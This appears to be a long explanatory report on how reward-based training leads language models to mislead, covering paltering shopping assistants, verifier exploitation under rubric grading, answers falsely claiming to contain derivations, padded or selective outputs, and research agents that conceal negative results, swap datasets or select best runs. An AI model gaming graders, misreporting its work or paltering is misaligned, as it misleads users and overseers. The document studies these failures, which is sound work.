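The assistants' prompts contained the unfavorable facts, and training didn't seem to make the models much worse at using them. Liang and colleagues tested this by asking each model a multiple-choice question about whether the product had the feature. They treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief, p, and compared this with what it claimed to the customer, y, which was 1 if it claimed that the feature was present and 0 if it didn't. Their Bullshit Index is

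1 − | r(p, y) |

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. A model that consistently claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, so a low index doesn't prove honesty.

The index rose by 0.285 after training. The researchers conclude that the model's commitment to reporting the truth had weakened more than its knowledge of the truth had. They acknowledge that the probability of a one-word answer may not fully capture what a model believes.

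Models can also palter, or mislead with true statements, without this kind of training. GPT-4o-mini's paltering increased by 11.5% when it was told to reason before answering, and by 9.7% when it was told to serve both the user and a company with conflicting interests. Paltering in a finished product therefore doesn't by itself show that a grader caused it. The shopping experiments are more informative because they compare the same model before and after training.

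### How paltering affected purchases

One customer asked which of three vacuum cleaners had a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles, and which of those was cheapest. Option A ($363) and option C ($302) had one. The list didn't specify the filter type for option B ($268). Before training, the assistant correctly recommended C. After training, it recommended B as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement". It pointed out that B was bagless and described C as a great option that cost a bit more.

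The trained assistant didn't mention that B's filter was unspecified, that C definitely had the right filter, or that B was heavy and noisy. Liang and colleagues present this as an example of paltering, and it comes close to a selectively complete output. But real answers often mix selected truths with unsupported claims, and this one also called B a popular choice among customers, which nothing in the assistant's information supported.

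To estimate how much harm each form did, the researchers fitted a linear regression:

Y = β₀ + β_E·E + β_W·W + β_P·P + β_U·U + ε

Y is the customer's true utility. E, W, P and U indicate whether the answer contains empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering or an unverified claim. Each coefficient β is the expected change in utility when the corresponding form is present and the other three stay the same, and ε is the error term.

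| Form | Coefficient before training | Coefficient after training |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Before training, paltering and unverified claims were about equally harmful. Afterward, paltering was clearly the most harmful of the four, with a coefficient of −0.89, almost as large as the difference between buying nothing and buying an unsuitable product.

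These coefficients are associations and don't prove that paltering caused the bad purchases. The regression has no separate variable for false claims, which were very common after training. If the same answers often contained both paltering and false claims, the false claims could have caused some of the harm attributed to paltering.

### How reliable are the paltering labels?

The measured increase in paltering depends on o3-mini's labels, so Liang and colleagues compared those labels with the judgments of 1,200 people. They used 30 conversations from the test of assistant roles, and ten people judged each conversation for each form. The raters agreed poorly. Krippendorff's α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.11 for paltering and ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

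o3-mini's labels for paltering matched the human raters' majority view in 70% of conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39. The labels always matched when at least 80% of the raters agreed with one another, but those were the clearest cases. In a follow-up study, 300 people read o3-mini's reasoning before giving their opinions, and they agreed with its paltering labels 92% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the reasoning probably influenced the participants' opinions.

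Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the raters saw only the user's questions and the assistant's answers. They often had to guess whether an answer had left out anything important, much as a grader without the source material would.

The increase in paltering could be real even if the labels are unreliable, because random errors would usually make the difference before and after training look smaller. A consistent error could exaggerate the increase, though, for instance if o3-mini treated enthusiastic sales language as a sign of paltering. The comparison with people also didn't include shopping conversations, where the increase was largest. The fall in true utility is more reliable evidence that the assistants misled customers, because it doesn't depend on these labels.

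### An earlier test with human evaluators

Before the shopping experiments, the best-known evidence came from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They tested whether training made wrong answers more convincing to people, using a task with long reading passages and a programming task.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one that had learned from human judgments of similar arguments and one that had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because the human evaluators in a pilot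 study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 to judge the programs. The evaluators had the passage and three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

| Task | Reward in training | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
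|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval of all outputs, right and wrong, also rose, by between 6.0% and 14.3%, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed.

Wen and colleagues report that the trained model both selected and invented evidence in the reading task, but they don't count how often it did each. In one example, it invented statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals. In another, it argued that characters in a story were aliens, not robots, by quoting parts of the passage that seemed to support this. The model had also selected and invented evidence before training, but evaluators found the evidence it gave after training more convincing.

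Even the arguments with selected quotations don't count as selectively complete outputs, because they defend a wrong answer. It's also unclear how much the model could have withheld. The paper's summary of its training data lists the question and answer options as the model's input, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the model was arguing about a text it couldn't see, and it would be unsurprising that it invented evidence. But some of its arguments quote the passage, which suggests that the list may be incomplete.

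In the programming task, the trained model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators tried. One of them passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for the problem, while a wrong program from the untrained model passed 58.3%. The evaluators caught the untrained model's error more easily because that program had a clearer structure.

As a control, the researchers trained models with rewards for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, this reward didn't depend on the argument, so the explanations stayed unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. The control suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers more persuasive.

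Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the original code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the three experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

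The failed replication did not test the other two experiments, but Chandna and colleagues argue that the bugs may explain much of the original evidence. The increases in approval of wrong answers are therefore weak evidence of what ordinary training does. The shopping experiments don't depend on the buggy code, but the two papers about them aren't independent, because the second analyzes models that the team trained for the first.

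## Why do many trained models say more rather than less?

Many graders give longer answers higher scores, and models trained against them often become wordier. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found this both in training with a separate reward model and in direct preference optimization. This tendency is a serious objection to the idea that training favors omission. The shopping assistants gained by hiding drawbacks because their evaluator couldn't check the products. But a grader that awards points for each relevant fact rewards a policy for including more of them, so a complete summary could outscore a selective one. The argument's third premise, that selective outputs score higher, would then be false.

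### Training with a weak and a strong verifier

The most detailed evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from a public collection called RubricHub. The researchers ran the training twice in each subject, changing only the verifier that decided which criteria an answer met. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b.

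Three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that were not used in training served as a panel to check the verifiers' decisions. On answers from the untrained model, the strong verifier's decisions matched the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria. The weak verifier's decisions matched on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were in giving too much credit. In science, 19.8% of its decisions gave credit when the panel did not, and only 4.4% withheld credit that the panel gave.

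To see what training was teaching the policy, the researchers compared its answers every 25 steps and picked out the criteria that the verifier had newly credited. They then calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If a policy gains 10 points of new credit and the whole panel rejects 4 of them, the rate is 40%. The measure probably understates the problem, because a point doesn't count as rejected if even one panel model accepts it.

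| Subject | Verifier | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase in exploitation as the smaller one. Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark used as an outside test. The policy trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong verifier finished at 0.316.

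The panel is itself made of language models. Their judgments agreed with those of medical and science experts about as well as human raters agree with one another on similar benchmarks, but the researchers don't rule out that the panel and the verifiers share blind spots. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

Calling three large models at every check is expensive, so the researchers propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric, sample some answers, and compare how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric in its prompt. The gap closes as the policy learns to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, this measure closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. But the target is still an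 answer written to satisfy the rubric, so the measure can't detect evidence that the rubric leaves out.

### Credit for missing content

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a verifier gave credit that the whole panel rejected. A language model described the reason for each error, and the researchers grouped the descriptions.

| Type of error | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
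| Partly met | 36.0% | The criterion required several elements, and the answer had only some of them |
| Inferred | 34.6% | The verifier inferred content that was absent or unstated |
| Imprecise | 29.4% | The answer covered a related idea or the general topic, but not the required claim |

The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of checking text against a rubric rather than the weaknesses of one model.

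About 71% of the wrong credits therefore involved content that was partly or wholly missing. This fits the clinical judges' trouble with incomplete notes, but it can't show that verifiers miss omissions more often than false statements, because most of these criteria require an answer to contain something. When a verifier wrongly credits one, the required content will usually be missing or inexact.

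The grading instructions also permit some omissions. The verifier must require every part of a criterion, but not every item in a list that follows "such as", "for example" or "including". The prompt gives the example of a criterion that requires ways to save electricity, such as lowering the thermostat, using LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices. An answer that mentions only LED bulbs passes. A summary of only the three favorable supplement trials might likewise pass a criterion that required "the trial results, including those without a benefit".

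### More complete but less accurate

A more accurate verifier did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare answers from the original model with answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged the answers without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Without the rubric, they also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

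| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The policy had learned to include more material, which made its answers worse overall by these judges' ratings.

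The rubrics may explain this, because they mostly reward answers for including something, such as a specific fact, a safety warning or clear formatting. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that these presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Training raised the weighted share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety-disclaimer criteria, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can often satisfy those with a stock sentence.

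Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the same prompts were followed through training, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more incorrect claims. But the proportion of incorrect claims was almost unrelated to the presence score, so longer answers seem to have accumulated errors mainly by making more claims. The researchers stress that these are correlations and do not show that the rubric's balance caused the padding. A direct test would retrain the policy with more weight on avoiding errors.

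The judges' preference for the original model also depends on their instructions, which told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Using the same prompt, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *EAT YOUR PRECISION* that one of their own trained models, whose answers averaged about 6,700 characters, beat the original in only 20.7% of comparisons. With a different judge prompt, the same model won 88.6%. The increase in completeness is therefore better supported than the size of the fall in overall quality, because the judges reported it even under instructions that favored short answers.

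### How an answer can be both padded and incomplete

The trained answers were almost three times as long, but they still lacked more than half, by weight, of the content listed in the presence criteria. A rubric score is a sum, so a policy can make up for a missing item by adding others that are easier to write.

Suppose a rubric for the supplement summary gives 4 points for the size of the effect and 2 points each for the usual dose, a theory of how the supplement works, advice to see a doctor, clear headings, and any trial without a benefit. A summary with everything except the unfavorable trials earns 12 of 14 points, or 0.86. A plain summary with the effect size and all five trials, but none of the other items, earns 6 points, or 0.43. The padded summary scores twice as high despite its omission. Adding an unfavorable trial would still earn it the last 2 points, so this rubric does reward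 completeness to some extent.

That reason no longer applies if no criterion mentions unfavorable trials. The padded summary then earns 12 out of 12, and adding the two missing trials can't raise its score, even with a perfect verifier. Under a length limit, such as the 2,000 tokens in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, adding them could lower the score.

A rubric can penalize an omission that its author anticipated. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a HealthBench rubric for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. It deducts 5 points if the answer doesn't recommend professional help for worsening headaches, tingling or weakness. Whoever wrote that criterion knew which warning signs mattered. Graders already have trouble detecting omissions in open-ended reviews, and the rubric's author may not know what unfavorable evidence exists until the policy has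 found it.

### Answers that claimed to contain a derivation

A rubric that names the required content doesn't ensure that an answer includes it if the verifier accepts a claim that the content is there. Wang and colleagues found an extreme case while comparing two ways to prepare a model for rubric-based training. The first fine-tuned the model on answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric. The second, on-policy distillation, had the model write its own answers and trained it to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word. The models prepared in these two ways then went through reinforcement learning with the open model Qwen3-32B as the verifier.

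One science task asked models to derive a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system, under a constraint on how close together particles could be. The fine-tuned model said that its answer presented the derivation, ran to at least 7,000 words and met the rubric criteria, but it did not supply the derivation. The verifier gave that response a perfect score of 1.000. The distilled model wrote out explicit formulas and scored 0.648.

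After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged claims of correctness in 75.2% of the fine-tuned model's answers and 1.7% of the distilled model's. The researchers had the same verifier grade the flagged answers again, telling it not to credit these claims and to quote the text that met each content criterion. The fine-tuned model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the distilled model's only from 0.894 to 0.889.

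New instructions worked much better here than for the clinical judges, perhaps because each criterion named the content that should have been present and the answers contained telltale sentences that the verifier could learn to flag. A summary that omits an unfavorable trial gives the verifier neither clue if the rubric doesn't mention the trial.

The false claims may have come from the fine-tuning data. The larger model was told to maximize the rubric score, so some of its answers may have claimed to meet the requirements, and reinforcement learning could then have amplified the habit. But a run without that instruction developed a similar fault. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, the model wrote an outline with instructions to provide a numerical example and discuss performance. The verifier gave it 30 out of 30. After 896 steps, a search for such outlines flagged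 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

High scores also made the fault hard to unlearn. By step 600, all eight answers to the same prompt received full rubric credit in 41.2% of cases. When every answer has the same rubric score, training on that score does not favor an answer with a real derivation.

The claim that these answers contained a derivation was false, so they are not selectively complete. They still show that an answer can get credit for completeness while containing less of what the user requested.

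### Why rewarding accuracy alone can favor saying less

If rewarding answers for what they include produces padding, a developer might reward accuracy instead. The simplest way is to score an answer by its precision, the share of its claims that are correct. But a model can raise its precision by leaving out any claim it might get wrong.

Suppose the policy states the result of each favorable supplement trial correctly 98% of the time. The reports of the two unfavorable trials are harder to read, and it gets those right only 80% of the time. A summary of the three favorable trials has an expected precision of 98%. For all five trials, the figure is

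(3 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.80) / 5 = 0.908

The selective summary scores higher, even though the complete one contains more correct information on average. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be correct than the average claim already in the summary. Rewarding precision therefore discourages uncertain claims, whether favorable or unfavorable, and would remove favorable evidence too if that were harder to report correctly.

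*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) used precision both to select training examples and as a reward. The researchers first had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers to each question, kept the one with the highest precision and fine-tuned the model on those answers. Across six benchmarks, average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. This fits the example, but the fine-tuning also taught the model to reason before answering, which could have affected how much it wrote.

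The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J

An automated checker splits the answer into T claims and uses web searches to count how many are supported, F. J is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The researchers varied λ and μ, the weights on detail and relevance, to see what each part of the reward did. In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

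| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

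When Chen and colleagues rewarded precision alone, answers contained fewer claims in total (about 40 instead of 46) but more supported ones. This doesn't match their warning that such a reward leads to much shorter answers.

The extra 1 in the denominator, which is there to avoid dividing by zero, may be part of the reason. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that it also rewards additional claims of the same precision. A single correct claim scores 1/2, and nine correct claims score 9/10. In the supplement example, the three-trial summary would score 2.94/4, or 0.735, and the five-trial summary 4.54/6, or 0.757, so the extra 1 reverses which summary wins. But the effect is small for long answers. At a precision of 70%, going from 30 claims to 40 raises the score by less than 0.01, so the formula may not account for the whole increase.

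### True statements that don't answer the question

When Chen and colleagues added the reward for detail, answers contained more supported claims but lost more comparisons. The model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law but almost nothing more about Wildes.

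Amatya and colleagues call true but irrelevant statements filler claims. They retrained five published methods for improving factual accuracy, including Chen and colleagues', from the same base model. Each method that wrote long answers included filler in between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies. In their version of Chen and colleagues' method, the reward rose with the number of filler claims, which gave the policy an incentive to pad its answers.

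The researchers have not shown that the policy responded to that incentive. Filler appeared in 36% of the method's biographies, at the low end of the range for methods that wrote long answers. In a separate reproduction of the original setup, the researchers used only a tenth of the published amount of optimization. Supported claims per biography fell slightly, from 12.1 to 10.9, instead of rising as Chen and colleagues had reported. The researchers accept that this tests the reduced amount of training, not the full method.

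Another of the five methods, FAITH, had the opposite effect. Its training data consisted of short answers to factual questions, and its reward model accepted any prediction contained in the reference answer. When asked for a biography, the trained model gave very brief replies, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. It still had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4%, compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. Its recall, measured against a target of 20 supported claims, was only 1.9%, compared with 47.2% for the untrained model. A developer comparing the models on precision alone would therefore have chosen FAITH, even though it gave readers the least information.

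### Combining precision with coverage

Ryu and colleagues tried to prevent both problems by rewarding precision and coverage together. They used the same starting model and medical questions as Mahmoud and colleagues, but a different verifier, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Coverage, C, is the usual weighted share of rubric criteria that an answer meets. Precision, P, is the share of the answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary.

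To decide which sentences are necessary, the grader matches them with the criteria they help to meet. Each criterion has one credit, which the matching sentences share equally. If four sentences repeat the same fact, each gets a quarter of a credit. A sentence can collect credit from several criteria, and the grader sets the minimum that counts as necessary. The reward, called FORK, is

F_β = (1 + β²) · P · C / (β² · P + C)

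With β = 1, this is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which is low whenever either one is low. A larger β gives coverage more weight. The table shows the results on medical questions, as graded by GPT-5.4.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Average length (characters) | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
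| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Rewarding coverage alone nearly quadrupled the length of answers. The combined reward kept most of the gain in coverage with much less padding. Adding two general criteria to the rubric, that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim be correct, made little difference. An instruction to avoid padding can have little influence if many other criteria still reward more content.

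The way the reward combined the two measures also mattered. When it was a simple average of precision and coverage, precision rose to 55.3% but coverage reached only 26.2%. A simple average lets a policy make up for a low score on one measure with a high score on the other, which is harder under the harmonic mean. The win rates come from the judge prompt that favors short, accurate answers, so they probably exaggerate the benefit. With the other prompt, FORK still won 84.8% of comparisons, but the wordier model mentioned earlier did slightly better.

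FORK can also penalize unfavorable evidence, because a sentence that serves no criterion counts as unnecessary and lowers precision even if it is true and important. The researchers tested their labels by deleting sentences, starting with those marked unnecessary, and coverage hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. But they measured coverage with the same rubrics, so the test could not detect the loss of evidence not included in those rubrics.

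The choice of rule can change which summary wins. Suppose, for example, that every statement is true and each trial or background fact takes one sentence. The padded summary contains the three favorable trials and three background facts.

| Scoring rule | Three favorable trials | Padded summary | All five trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, rubric names the favorable trials and background facts | 0.50 | **1.00** | 0.50 |
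| Coverage, rubric names all five trials | 0.60 | 0.60 | **1.00** |
| Precision as share of correct claims | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chen and colleagues' precision term, F / (T + 1) | 0.75 | **0.86** | 0.83 |
| FORK (β = 1), rubric names only the favorable trials | **1.00** | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| FORK (β = 1), rubric names all five trials | 0.75 | 0.55 | **1.00** |

With a coverage reward and an incomplete rubric, omitting the unfavorable trials doesn't change the score. A summary with all five trials and the background facts would also score 1.00. With the same incomplete rubric, FORK creates an incentive to omit, because adding the two unfavorable trials lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.75. With a complete rubric, FORK strongly favors the full account. A penalty for unnecessary content therefore makes it more important that the rubric list the unfavorable evidence.

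### What happened after a length penalty

Developers can also attack padding directly by subtracting points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and a published reward model as the grader. They changed the reward to

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

and ran the training with λ at 0, 4 and 8, four times each. At λ = 4, a caveat of 25 tokens costs one point, so it lowers the total unless it raises the reward model's score by more than that.

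The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the researchers attribute the changes in both to the penalty and not to reinforcement learning in general.

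A reward model can favor several superficial features at once, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. If a developer removes the advantage of one, training can still raise the score through the others, an effect called reward bias substitution. Leaving out a caveat makes an answer both shorter and more confident, so a length penalty could plausibly encourage selective omission. But dropping repetition and hedging words could also make answers shorter and more confident, so the change in confidence alone doesn't show which happened.

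Ordinary tests can miss the substitution. A developer might estimate how strongly scores depend on length in a fixed set of answers, subtract that effect, and then check the same set to confirm that it is gone. The check will always pass because the developer fitted the correction to those answers. But training then changes the answers the policy writes, and the features may be related differently in the new ones.

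Lamparth and colleagues prove that a score based only on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish among a successful correction, a shift to another bias, and an overcorrection that lowers true quality. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because two reward functions can perform equally well on the set and still lead to different policies. Developers can distinguish the outcomes by testing the answers the policy writes after training while tracking several features at once. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none included the evidence needed to confirm success.

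They recommend testing each correction by optimizing at least two different starting models against the new reward, then reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) as well as correctness. To detect selective omission, a developer would also need to count the unfavorable facts that the trained model had available and left out.

The evidence from rubrics, precision rewards and length penalties rules out any general tendency for graders to favor saying less. Whether training favors saying more or less depends on the scoring rule, which can push a model toward longer answers without making it disclose unfavorable evidence.

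## Do AI research agents report their results selectively?

AI research agents often leave limitations and unfavorable results out of their papers, although researchers who closely inspected two agents' work found nothing hidden. A research agent uses a language model to plan a study, write and run the code, and write up the results. Its papers are a good test of selective reporting because investigators can compare them with logs of the experiments it ran and see which results it left out.

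### Choosing the best of five

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each agent tries several versions of an experiment and uses a built-in reward function to choose which version to develop further or report. This is a form of best-of-n sampling, with the reward function as the grader.

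The risk depends on which scores the reward function uses. Machine-learning researchers normally fit a model on training data, compare versions on validation data, and keep the test data for one final check. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, they are choosing partly for luck, and the score they report is too high.

Luo and colleagues took five candidate results from each of 20 research projects. Each project's five candidates had the same ranking on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A reward function that ignored test scores would have made the same choices after the reversal. The table shows what each system chose in 200 trials with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

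| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| One of the middle three | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems relied on test scores. The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily, choosing the candidate with the best test score about half the time, even though that candidate had the worst training and validation scores. The experiment ended when the systems chose a candidate, so it didn't test whether the finished paper would have mentioned the other four.

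Another of their experiments did examine finished papers. The researchers gave each system a dataset in which 20% or 30% of the test labels were wrong, so a sound method could score only about 80% or 70%. In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this. It reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of those runs. Agent Laboratory also replaced the dataset in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither replacement. A reader who doesn't know about the replacement will misunderstand such a score, even if it is accurate for the replacement data.

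The systems didn't always choose the favorable option. The researchers also supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy, one based on shapes in the data and one on colors, and made one look worse. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it looked worse. When they listed the color measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape measure, which looked better, in the other three. Its choices seem to have depended more on the measures' order in the instructions than on which one looked better.

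### Many near-identical runs

A more direct case of selective reporting comes from InnovationEval, an evaluation of research agents that Owen published at the research organization Epoch AI in October 2026. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents carried out many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew about it. Removing the selection that fell outside the task's scope left little of the claimed improvement.

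An agent that picks the best run separately for each dataset can report an improvement where none exists. Suppose that repeated runs of the same method differ only by chance, with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1 point on each dataset. The best of 20 runs will then score about 1.9 points above the average. Picking the best run for each dataset therefore raises the score on every dataset, and the overall average, by about 1.9 points. If there were four datasets and the agent had to submit the same run for all of them, the best run's overall average would be only about 0.9 points too high.

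Each submitted score is real, so a reader can't detect selective reporting by checking the score. The reader would also need to know how many other runs there were. Investors face the same difficulty with a hedge fund that hides its early record.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own study found a different fault, misattributed numbers. They examined papers by nine agents on 15 open research problems, and human annotators traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the agent's files, but they belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. This kind of error is a false statement rather than an omission, and the number isn't necessarily more favorable than the right one. Investigators can't clear a paper just by finding its numbers in the logs, because a check of that kind accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

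### How often agents omit limitations

The largest count comes from Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 research tasks and gave each task to eight agents, for a total of 800 runs. In each run, the agent worked from an initial idea to a final report and then reviewed its own work. An AI judge with access to the code, logs, data and report checked each run for 45 kinds of failure. The table lists some of the most common, and a run can count in several rows.

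| Failure | Share of 800 runs |
|---|---|
| Found a critical flaw but reported the same conclusion anyway | 82.5% |
| Overclaimed and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| Described a method that the code didn't implement | 72.1% |
| Omitted critical limitations | 62.2% |
| Left contrary evidence unaddressed | 60.8% |
| Made a claim that no run supported | 60.5% |

The first row shows that the agents often had the unfavorable information, because they had written it down in their own reviews. In one task, an agent forecasting heating and cooling loads discovered that its baseline was broken. One line of code would have fixed it, but the agent left it alone and opened its abstract with a claim that depended on the broken baseline.

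False statements were about as common as omissions in these runs, so the results don't suggest that agents had replaced one with the other. But the rate of invented results varied much more between agents. The judge found them in 3 of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max, whereas overclaiming with concealed negative results was among the ten most common failures for all eight agents. One would expect this if developers had found it easier to train models not to invent results than not to conceal them. But the agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish the reason.

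The percentages depend on the judge's labels, which agreed fairly well with those of human experts on 50 runs (Cohen's kappa of 0.75). That kappa covers all 45 kinds of failure together, so agreement on omitted limitations alone could be higher or lower. The 78.1% figure also combines overclaiming with concealment, so it isn't a rate of omission. Each task appears eight times among the 800 runs, so a few tasks that tend to lead to overclaiming could have a large effect on the totals.

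### Agents that gave up their best claims

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found almost the opposite in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave two agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that weren't yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to specialized processors for its experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both submissions.

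The researchers read the raw model outputs and all the code the agents had saved, and found no evidence that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. Both agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. One had planned to show that personality traits trained into a model would carry over to other behavior, but dropped that claim after an early test found no effect. It later ran a fair comparison with a rival method, which overturned its new headline claim too. When the other agent got a result that seemed to reverse its negative finding, it checked the statistics and found an error.

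These papers had reporting problems. One reviewer thought the results were clearly due to "post hoc choices". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which overstates a negative result. Some of the researchers' collaborators argued that settling on a negative result so early was similar to gaming the evaluation.

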